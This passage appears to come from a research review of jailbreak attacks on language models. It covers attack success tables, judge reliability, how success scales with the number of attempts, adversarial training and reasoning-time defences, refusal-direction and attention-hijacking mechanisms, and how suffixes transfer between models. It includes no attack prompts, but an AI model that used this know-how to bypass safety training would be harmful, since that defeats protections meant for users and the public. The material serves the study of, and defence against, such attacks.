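| Method | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
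| GCG, which needs the weights | 82 | 60 | 0 |
| Best-of-N | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| PAIR, with 512 replies | 85 | 40 | 12 |
| Model trained on earlier GCG suffixes | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbreak-R1, trained by reinforcement learning | 88 | 68 | 17 |
| Diffusion model before training | 68 | 50 | 25 |
| Diffusion model after training | 97 | 80 | 72 |

The trained diffusion model was only about 8 or 9 points ahead of the next best method on the two ordinary models, but it succeeded nearly three times as often as any other method on the defended model. GCG had no successes on the defended model, even though it could use the gradient. Best-of-N did better than PAIR on Llama 3 and worse on Qwen. The model trained only on old suffixes did worst, or tied for worst, on all three targets.

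The 512 replies don't include those that the diffusion model needed during training, so the comparison overstates its efficiency for an attacker with only one request. With many requests, the number of training replies per request becomes small. On Qwen, the trained diffusion model did better with 100 attempts than any other method did with 500. It could also be reused on some other models. A diffusion model trained against Qwen succeeded on 92.5% of requests to GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with a content filter, according to the automated judge. Reuse worked less well when one model was much more robust than the other.

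### Judges, requests and query limits

Success rates for the same attack can differ widely between studies. GCG succeeded on 56% of requests to Llama 2 in Zou and colleagues' test, but on only 2% in Chao and colleagues' test. Both tests used the same version of Llama 2 and the same number of steps and candidates, but they used different requests and different judges.

Their judge was strict about what counted as a jailbreak. Compared with the majority view of three people on 100 replies, it wrongly counted 7% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks and missed 47% of the real ones. They chose it because they considered false alarms the worse mistake. Other judges make different errors. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that one widely used judge agreed with people on 82% of replies and another on 69%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six and finds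 that the choice of judge is an important source of differences between results.

Judging errors cause more trouble when the judge also guides the search, because the search then keeps prompts whose replies are wrongly counted as harmful along with prompts that do produce harmful replies. Limbach and colleagues checked by hand a sample of the replies that their judge had counted as harmful, and they estimate that automated judges can overstate success by up to 213%. An error that large would make a true success rate of 20% appear as 63%. The trained attacker still did better than the untrained one after they corrected for this, though only one member of the research team did the labelling.

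The choice of requests can also shift the results. In the same study, the trained attacker scored higher on the 40 new requests than on the 60 training requests. Most of the older methods did too, so the new requests were probably a little easier. The trained attacker's higher scores therefore don't mean that it was better at unfamiliar requests than at familiar ones.

A low query limit can make a model look robust. PAIR's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 20% to 40% when Limbach and colleagues raised the limit to 512 replies. In the experiments with Jev, most of the successful searches needed more than 1,000 queries, and the share of changed answers was still rising when the searches stopped at 2,000.

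## Measurements of success against computing budget

An attack's success rate depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. Researchers who measure the rate at several computing budgets can see how fast it rises, and can sometimes predict how often an attacker with a larger budget would succeed.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt to get a poem from the cheese chatbot succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is:

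1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success when p = 0.001, and about 69,300 when p = 0.00001. For small p the number is about 0.693/p, so a defence that makes success a hundred times rarer forces the attacker to send a hundred times as many prompts for the same chance.

Some requests in a test set are usually much harder than others. Suppose half have p = 0.01 and half have p = 0.00001, for an average of about 0.005. The table compares this mixed set with a uniform one, in which every request has the average p.

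| Attempts per request | Easy half | Hard half | Whole mixed set | Uniform set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.1% | 32% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

With one attempt per request, the two sets have indistinguishable success rates. After 1,000 attempts, the rates differ by 49 percentage points. All further gains on the mixed set come from its hard half, so the hardest requests determine the shape of the curve at large budgets.

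### Best-of-N and the power law

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured success against the number of attempts on the leading chatbots of the time. They took 159 requests that a model should refuse, made small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation, and sent up to 10,000 versions of each. They checked by hand the replies that an automated judge had flagged. The attack succeeded for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they sent each request to Sonnet once, unchanged, 0.6% succeeded.

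With 500 attempts on each of three models, randomly changing the text gave success rates between 3.5 and 22 times as high as resending the original. But a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time, so the attack relies more on luck than on finding a dependable weakness.

The results roughly fitted a power law:

−ln(success rate) = a × N^−b

Sonnet's success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of the success rate fell from 0.89 to 0.25, or by a factor of about 1.9 for each tenfold increase in attempts. A power law fitted to these two points gives success rates of 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted their curves to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rates at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models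 that were easiest to break.

Requests that took more attempts on one model tended to take more on others. For most pairs of models, the rank correlation between the numbers of attempts was 0.6 to 0.8.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how a mixed set of requests can produce a power law. They assume that p, the chance that a single attempt at a request succeeds, varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. After N attempts, the requests that have never worked are mostly those with p below about 1/N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with p that low is proportional to N^−α, where α is a constant, so the failure rate falls in the same way. If α is 0.4, each tenfold increase in attempts leaves 40% of the previous failures,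 so a failure rate of 50% would drop to 20%, then to 8%. When the success rate is close to 100%, this law is nearly the same as the one Hughes and colleagues fitted.

Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts per request and predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points over 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The more obvious method, putting each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts, had an average error of 12 points. It gives any request that failed all 100 attempts zero chance of success, however many more attempts are made.

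The best attack can depend on the budget. On GPT-4.1 mini, random text changes succeeded less often than a trained suffix generator when each had one attempt, but overtook it within 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, random changes had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for the generator.

### Whether the power law holds

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that when they sent requests without a searched suffix, the share that failed on every attempt fell as a power law in the number of attempts. With a suffix found by GCG, failures on a small Llama model fell much faster, eventually exponentially. They attribute the exponential decline to a minimum chance of success per attempt. If even the hardest request succeeds 1% of the time, at most about 0.004% of requests should fail on all 1,000 attempts. Under a power law, some requests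 have a chance of success arbitrarily close to zero. On a stronger commercial model, the power law held even under attack.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed power law and the explanation for the exponential part. Biroli uses a model from the physics of glass, in which each request has a barrier and each random change to the request adds another barrier of random height. The chance of success falls exponentially with the total height. The model uses five numbers to describe how the barriers vary, and it implies that the logarithm of a request's average success chance roughly follows a bell curve. Extremely small chances are rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the exponent grows as the attacker makes more attempts. In one test, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. A tenfold increase in attempts leaves 79% of the failures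 when the exponent is 0.1 and 1% when it is 2.

Biroli fitted the statistical model to the results of up to 100 random changes per request and predicted the share of requests that would survive 10,000 changes. On two Qwen models, these predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta distribution's were off by factors of about 1.7 and 2.

Biroli attributes the exponential part of the curve to the test set having only 400 requests. Once attacks on all but the hardest request have almost certainly succeeded, the curve reflects only the chance that all N attempts on that request fail, (1 − p)^N, which is exponential in N. A larger set would probably contain an even harder request, so the curve would become exponential later. Biroli confirmed this by testing random subsets of different sizes. However, these experiments used only random noise and random character changes, so they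 don't rule out a minimum value of p above zero when the attacker uses a suffix found by search, as in the experiments by Halder and colleagues.

Biroli's success rates depend heavily on the judge. In a blind check, people confirmed only 14% of the jailbreaks that one judge flagged on the smaller Qwen model, and 79% of those flagged by another. The new curve still predicted better than the older ones under both judges. If the exponent does grow, a forecast from a short test will make a model look safer than it is. That would explain why Hughes and colleagues' predictions were too low for the models that were easiest to jailbreak.

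### How close sampling comes to the best attack

In *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the attack, called LIAR, doesn't make random spelling changes. A small language model, GPT-2, writes N continuations of a request, and the attacker keeps the one that works best on the target. Their theorem bounds the gap between this attack and an ideal attacker by:

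KL / (N − 1)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the ideal attacker's prompts differ from those GPT-2 tends to write. If KL is 20, the bound is 0.2 with 101 samples and 0.02 with 1,001.

The bound can't always apply to the plain success rate. Suppose only one continuation works, and GPT-2 writes it once in a billion samples. The ideal attacker always uses it, so the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of a billion, or 20.7. With 1,001 samples, the formula gives a gap of about 0.02, but the chance of sampling the right continuation is only about one in a million. Sampling approaches the best attack quickly only when good prompts aren't too rare among the generator's samples.

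LIAR's average success rate across six target models on 104 requests was 33% with one attempt, 60% with 10 and 79% with 100. The first tenfold increase removed 41% of the failures and the second removed 49%, which is weak evidence of the growing exponent that Biroli describes. GCG succeeded 86% of the time with one suffix per request, but each suffix took about 15 minutes to find, while LIAR could write 100 continuations in about 8 seconds.

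That comparison measures time, and a different unit can favour a different attack. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four families of attack by the attacker's computation and finds that prompting methods use it more efficiently than optimisation methods. It fits the results with a curve in which success rises quickly and then levels off. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues against using computation as the common unit, because outsiders usually can't know how much a closed model uses and a single total hides differences between the kinds of resources used. It counts calls to the target model instead. Calls would also matter most to an attacker who fears having their account suspended, though someone running an open model at home would care more about computation.

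### Larger models and adversarial training

The defender can also use more computation, either for a larger model or for adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) compared attackers' and defenders' use of computation on models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. Most of the models were classifiers, which makes it easy to tell whether an attack has worked. Their tasks included detecting spam and deciding whether a film review was positive.

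Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. GCG succeeded on almost 100% of film reviews against the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% against the largest. But on spam, its success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. In a test of refusals by chat models, the larger models resisted better, which Howe and colleagues attributed to the safety training those models had already received.

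The success rate rose smoothly as the attacks used more computation, on models of every size, both before and after adversarial training.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Large models needed fewer rounds than small ones to become equally robust, but they needed more computation in total because each round used more.

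Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On the spam task, doubling the compute used for adversarial training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed, at every model size tested. If each doubling raised the attacker's compute by 40%, for instance, then after ten doublings the defender would be using 1,024 times as much compute and the attacker only 29 times as much.

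The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. When the defender spent a given share of the original training compute on adversarial training, the attacker had to spend a larger share to break a larger model. Howe and colleagues conclude that attacks could eventually require more compute than defence if the trend continues. But the defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these tests runs a new search for every example, so the attacker's total compute also depends on the number of attacks. A better search algorithm would also reduce the compute each attack needs, without any change to the model.

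Training also protected best against attacks like those used in training. After training on adversarial text at the end of a prompt, larger models resisted text inserted slightly earlier fairly well, but no model reliably resisted text at the beginning.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of language models, with one model writing attacks against the other, and found that success dropped sharply when the target was more capable than the attacker. GCG does not have this limitation because it uses the target's own gradient. A model that resists attacks written by weaker language models may therefore still be vulnerable to a gradient search, or to a stronger attacking model released later.

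### Letting the model reason for longer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developer can let it write more of them. OpenAI researchers tested this as a defence in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, the models o1-preview and o1-mini had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker could fill. The attacker might try to make the model answer 42 whatever the problem. Some attacks filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour, and others used a language model to write an attack and revise it up to 25 times.

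With the attacker's effort held fixed, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the attacker planted instructions in a web page. The model had received no adversarial training for these tasks. In a few cases, a little extra reasoning at first helped the attacker. For example, when the attacker's goal was to make the model multiply its answer by seven, a model that barely reasoned couldn't follow the attacker's instructions.

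Longer reasoning did not help when the rule was unclear. An attacking model could reword a forbidden request until answering it was arguably allowed, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Some prompts also made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. At every level except the lowest, the attack succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones. The researchers think the model was often stuck in unproductive loops in those cases.

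Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was allowed to reason. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, which is far less protection than the arithmetic tests suggest.

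Extra reasoning also gave limited protection against altered images. On a set of altered photographs, attacks on a version of o1 that could read images succeeded 46% of the time at the start and 39% at the highest level of reasoning. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that extra computation helps most when the attacked input is made of parts that resemble the model's training data. By their account, more reasoning helps little if the model can't make sense of the altered picture.

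They tested three related models that read images, one with no adversarial training, one with light and one with heavy. The attacker changed the pixels to make the model misreport, for example, the shape of a ball. The defender spent extra computation on a longer prompt, which stated the right answer up to five times and told the model to trust the text over the picture. Under large pixel changes, the longer prompt raised the number of steps the attacker needed from 6 to 7 for the model with no adversarial training, from 7 to 9 for the one with light training, and from 25 to 63 for the one with heavy training. Under smaller pixel changes, which stay closer to the training data, it also raised the number for the lightly trained model from 19 to 27.

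McDonald and colleagues also tried step-by-step reasoning on the altered photographs. Accuracy rose from 62% to 73% for the heavily trained model and from 56% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one. A much larger model with 90 billion weights and no such training improved only from 27% to 27.5%, so size didn't make up for the missing training.

According to both studies, longer reasoning helps a model apply a rule if the rule is clear and the model can interpret the attacked input, but reasoning alone gives little protection against altered images. OpenAI's text results are consistent with the need for some initial robustness, since most of the attacks used ordinary words that the models could already read.

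*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that small open models also become more robust when they reason for longer. But if the attacker can see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning makes the model less robust. A likely reason is that a longer text has more places where something the attacker wants can appear.

This defence also burdens ordinary users. If longer reasoning makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. But the defender usually can't tell in advance which requests are attacks, so it has to use longer reasoning on every request.

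### Predictions for well-defended systems

Most of these curves come from small open models or from chatbots released before 2026, and few of the tests went beyond 10,000 attempts per request. Such a test may produce no successes against a well-defended system, in which case no curve can be fitted. If each attempt has a 0.0001 chance of success, a test of 1,000 attempts will produce no successes about 90% of the time, but an attacker who makes 6,930 attempts has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

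The fitted distributions also assume that every request has some chance of working. If a defence reduces p to exactly zero for a tenth of the requests, the success rate can never pass 90%, but a power law fitted to the early results would still predict that it approaches 100%. A short test can't distinguish a request that never works from one that works once in a million attempts.

The formulas assume that the system stays the same while the attacker keeps trying. A company can suspend an account after a few suspicious prompts or change its filters during an attack, and an attacker can respond by switching methods. After either change, success would follow a new curve that the earlier measurements can't predict.

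## Studies of why found inputs work and carry over to other models

A search finds suffixes that lower a loss but doesn't show why they work. Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for an explanation in the numbers the model computes as it processes a suffix, and test the explanation by changing those numbers. Most of these studies use suffixes found by GCG, the gradient-guided search, on fairly small open models.

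A language model represents each token as a list of often a few thousand numbers, called activations, which it updates in a series of layers. In every layer, a component called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. A few marker tokens follow the user's text to open the model's turn, and the model computes the first token of its reply from the activations at the last marker. The information that makes the reply start with "Sorry" rather than "Sure" must therefore have reached that marker.

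### A direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) report that much of the difference between refusing and complying lies along a single direction in a model's activations. They averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. Suppose the activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 2) for requests the cheese chatbot should refuse and (1, 2) for all others. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number separates the two groups. Setting that number to zero removes the direction, and adding 4 to it gives an ordinary request the activations of a forbidden one.

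Arditi and colleagues tried this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Removing the direction throughout the model sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests. Adding it in a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. After the removal, scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed in most models, but scores on a test of common misconceptions fell by 1 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family.

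These interventions show that the direction affects refusal, but other things can affect it too. With the direction removed, the smallest Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 requests when it had no system prompt, but to 22.6% with its default system prompt. Arditi and colleagues also note that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the same method on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

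Arditi and colleagues then ran a smaller test, using one model and one adversarial suffix, to see how a suffix found by search affects this direction. They took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refused and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strong with the random suffixes, but the adversarial suffix weakened it until the activations resembled those for harmless requests.

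### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found that refusal has a more complicated structure. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they used gradients to look for directions that control refusal, instead of subtracting averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that controlled refusal, as did any mixture of them with positive weights.

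Perpendicular directions can still influence each other, because later layers mix the activations. The researchers therefore looked for directions that pass a stricter test, in which removing one leaves the strength of the other unchanged in every layer, and found several. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once produced more jailbreaks, and removing four or more worked better than removing the direction found by averaging. The researchers also used GCG to check that text can affect one of these directions. The resulting suffixes weakened it and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself.

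In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the two findings. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model can't do. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet in three different models, adding any one of the directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

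Removing directions revealed larger differences. Without the safety direction, the models rarely refused unsafe requests, but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. Changing a single direction is therefore a good way to increase refusal, but a less complete way to remove it.

Refusing a request also seems distinct from detecting that it is harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 experiments that found separate directions for the two in a model's activations. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the activations still represented the request as harmful. This may explain an apparent conflict that Arditi and colleagues mention with an earlier study, which found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harm.

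### Avoiding a refusal without getting an answer

If suffixes work by weakening the refusal direction, a search that targets that direction should find effective ones. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) tested this on Llama 2 7B. It compared ordinary GCG with searches for suffixes that weaken the direction, either at one layer and token or throughout the model. Each search ran for 200 steps. The table shows the percentage of replies to harmful requests that contained no standard refusal phrase, and the percentage that each of two automated judges classified as harmful.

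| Condition | No refusal phrase | Harmful (LlamaGuard) | Harmful (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary GCG suffix | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffix aimed at the direction in one place | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| Suffix aimed at the direction everywhere | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Direction removed from the activations | 98 | 54 | 62 |

The suffixes did far worse than removing the direction according to the judges, although their results in the first column are nearly as good. The phrase count is a poor measure of success because even with no suffix, 39% of the replies contained none of the listed phrases, yet none was harmful. The suffixes mostly stopped the model from refusing in the usual words without making it answer.

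Cakar and colleagues interpret the advantage of the broadest target as a sign that the model's refusal mechanism is spread over many layers and tokens, but they acknowledge that a broader target may simply give the search a more informative gradient. In a separate test with an ordinary target text, the share of replies without refusal phrases fell from 58% on the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 model to 34% on the 4-billion version and 0% on the 12-billion version. Their computing budget was limited, so a longer search might have succeeded on the largest model.

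### Suffixes that draw attention away from the request

Arditi and colleagues also looked at the eight attention components that contributed most to the refusal direction. These normally copy information from the user's request. With the adversarial suffix in place, they copied mainly from the suffix, so less information about the harmful request reached the last marker.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied this effect on a much larger scale. They used GCG to find 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and combined them with 741 requests. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

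To find out what caused the jailbreaks, researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the markers that follow it in 1,000 successful cases. Nearly all the jailbreaks then failed. Blocking the suffix's other routes, such as the one to the opening words of the reply, stopped only a few. The route to the markers might have mattered only because it produced the word "Sure", so the researchers repeated the test with an agreeable opening already in place. For most suffixes, the block still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks.

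They also ran the test in reverse, using 300 pairs of attacks. Each pair had one failed and one successful attack on the same request. They copied the output of attention at the markers from the successful attack into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded, although their text hadn't changed.

Attention adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens, so researchers can calculate each part's share of the total. Suppose the request for a cheese poem normally supplies 60% of what reaches the last marker, and the chatbot refuses. If a suffix supplies 90% and the request only 5%, the chatbot computes its first token almost as if the request were absent. In the upper half of Gemma's layers, GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other added text, including handwritten orders to comply.

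Suffixes that contributed more also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where the relationship was strongest, which leaves much of the variation between suffixes unexplained. The correlation persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attempts the model had refused, so it isn't just a side effect of success.

In a final test, the researchers took the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to the markers and reduced them to a tenth of their size. On sets of attacks chosen to succeed about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by about 2 points at most. The attacks were made before the change, so the results are better evidence about what causes the jailbreaks than about how well the change would work as a defence.

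Attention capture and the weakening of the refusal direction are probably two stages of the same process. The suffix draws attention away from the request, and the activations at the markers then lack the information that would have produced a refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much the suffix contributes but not which directions it strengthens, so the evidence linking the two stages still comes mainly from the single suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied.

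### Safety training that affects mainly the opening words

Safety training often leaves a model with little tendency to change course later in its reply, which helps explain why capturing a few markers can work. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measures how much safety training changes a model's next-token probabilities at each position in the reply. Most of the change is in the first few tokens.

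Suppose safety training raises the cheese chatbot's probability of starting with "Sorry" from 1% to 99%. Once the reply begins "Sure, here is a poem about", the probability that the next word is "cheese" may be almost the same as before training. The paper tests this idea by controlling how replies begin. A model without safety training became about as safe as a trained one when the researchers made it start with a simple refusal. A trained model quickly became unsafe if its reply started with anything other than a refusal.

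This helps explain why GCG's usual target, an agreeable opening phrase, works as a substitute for a full answer. But it can't fully explain why the suffixes work, because Ben-Tov and colleagues found that many GCG suffixes produced more jailbreaks than a meaningless suffix even when the reply already began with agreement.

Safety training's effect may be concentrated at the start of a response for several reasons. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) notes that people usually refuse in their first words, so the training examples do too. Training also penalizes large changes to the model, and changing the first few tokens is an efficient way to change everything that follows. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for two common training methods. Even before safety training, a model can continue a refusal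 once the opening is long enough. After "Sorry, I can't help with", for example, it already gives the rest of the refusal a high probability, so the loss is low and training changes little at later positions.

The concentration results from the training method and can be changed. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess each request and write down a decision before it replies. The effect of this training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision instead of at the first token. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, so the decision is an important point of control.

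### Suffixes as features of ordinary text

A suffix found by search may look like noise to a person but represent a feature the model learned from ordinary data. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, took this idea from research on image classifiers, where some adversarial changes are patterns the classifiers also use on normal images. To test it on language models, they collected 1,000 harmless prompts and rewrote the replies in one style, either as poems or as lists of points. They then searched for a single suffix that would produce that style on any prompt.

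On Llama 2 7B, both suffixes produced the intended style on about 87% of new harmless prompts. With the list suffix added, the model also complied with 67.8% of 520 harmful requests, although the search had used no harmful text. The poem suffix did not work on any of them. On Mistral 7B, which has weaker safety training, the success rates were 88.3% for the list suffix and 66.8% for the poem suffix.

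Zhao and colleagues then searched for suffixes that produced harmful replies and added them to harmless prompts. Some of these suffixes also gave the replies a recognisable style, such as heavy use of simple program code, but the researchers could not identify a style for others.

The poem suffix failed on Llama 2, so a strong effect on style isn't enough. In a version of the experiment without the restriction to real tokens, the activations for a harmful request with the list suffix had a correlation of 0.78 with those for the suffix alone. With the poem suffix, the activations had a correlation of 0.95 with those for the request alone. This fits the attention account, in which a suffix works by drawing attention away from the request. A list of points may also resemble the way a chatbot usually starts a helpful answer, in which case the search had found another way to reach the usual target.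 The experiments show that a suffix learned from harmless data can defeat safety training, but not that most GCG suffixes work this way.

Attention capture has the strongest experimental support of these explanations, because researchers can stop jailbreaks by blocking it and create them by copying it. The evidence for all of the explanations comes mainly from models that a search can break. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GCG was ineffective on both of the models it studied, so the researchers had to use suffixes from another source.

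### Transfer from 2023 to the present

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes found on two open Vicuna models also worked on closed models. The suffixes succeeded 87.9% of the time on GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4 and 66% on PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. The results for the first three models led many people to believe that such suffixes work on nearly any chatbot.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the belief that suffixes found on some models also work on others, using 13 open models. They repeated the search on three of the original combinations of source models, found three suffixes for each, and measured how much each suffix increased the rate of harmful replies. The average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes found on either the 7-billion-weight or the 13-billion-weight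 version of Llama 2 didn't work on the other.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They used a more varied set of requests and a judge that checked replies for harmful content, whereas the original study checked for refusal phrases. They also warn that OpenAI could have blocked the known suffixes between the two studies.

Transfer depended heavily on the type of safety training. Suffixes often transferred to models that had learned to refuse by copying example replies, but rarely to models trained on preferences between replies. The preference-trained models also resisted direct attack. On Llama 2 13B, suffixes found on that same model raised the rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 points. Some suffixes may therefore fail to transfer simply because the target is hard to break by any method.

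More recent figures vary just as widely. *SALSA*, published in November 2026, reports how well suffixes transfer to other models when a generator makes 100 of them per request. Two generators succeeded on 98% and 99% of requests to GPT-3.5. On GPT-4o, a generator trained on suffixes from Llama 2 alone succeeded on 1% of requests. Adding suffixes from two other older models to its training data raised this to 22%. A different generator, trained on suffixes from Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, reached 45%. The generators also differ in design, so the choice of source models may not explain the whole gap.

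Readable attacks can also transfer to newer models, though again unevenly. The invented conversations that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found on open models worked far more often on GPT-5 than on Claude Opus 4.7.

### What predicts transfer

One proposed cause is shared training data. Vicuna's developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so it may have picked up some of GPT-3.5's weaknesses. This would explain why suffixes found on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5 and so badly on Claude 2, but differences in safety training could also explain the 2023 figures.

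In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested a more general version of the idea. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made with 33 techniques, on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights. To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each prompt, listed the 100 others with the most similar activations in each model. They then measured how much the two models' lists overlapped. If the lists for a prompt share 50 entries, the overlap is 50 out of 150 distinct prompts, or a third.

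For every pair of models with a high overlap, a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other well. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so similarity seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary. To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's replies to harmless requests. The two models' activations became more alike, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator transferred better to the original. The training data included none of the original's replies to harmful requests, so the shared weakness must come from how the models represent text in general.

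Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, also studied the refusal direction. They used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 requests, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. On most models, the best predictor of success was how far a suffix pushed the activations away from the refusal direction. With the other factors at their average, a push one standard deviation stronger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and 37 on Llama 2. On Vicuna, the strength of the refusal direction without a suffix predicted success better.

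Similarity in meaning between the old request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation in success, so a suffix found for one request is not much more likely to work on a similar request than on an unrelated one. The push, the request's initial refusal strength and the size of other changes in the activations together explained 19% to 69%, depending on the model.

The causal tests gave weaker results. Rewording requests to alter the strength of the refusal direction changed success as expected, but the correlations were only −0.08 and −0.18. Rewarding a stronger push during the search raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1%, but too large a reward lowered it.

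Suffixes found on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to jailbreak, worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than suffixes found on Qwen worked on Llama. This may be because an attack that overcomes stronger safety training is more than strong enough to overcome weaker training. If so, a closed model that resists suffixes found on weakly defended open models could become more vulnerable when someone publishes the weights of a better-defended one.

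### How much protection secret weights give

Keeping a model's weights secret prevents a gradient search on that model but doesn't protect it against suffixes that transfer from other models. A low transfer rate for a single suffix can be misleading, because an attacker can try many. In the *SALSA* experiments, trying one generated suffix per request succeeded on 5% of requests to Llama 2 13B, and trying 100 succeeded on 96%. On GPT-4o, trying 100 succeeded on 45% of requests. If all the requests were equally hard and the attempts independent, each suffix would have had only about a 0.6% chance of success on GPT-4o, which a small test could easily miss.

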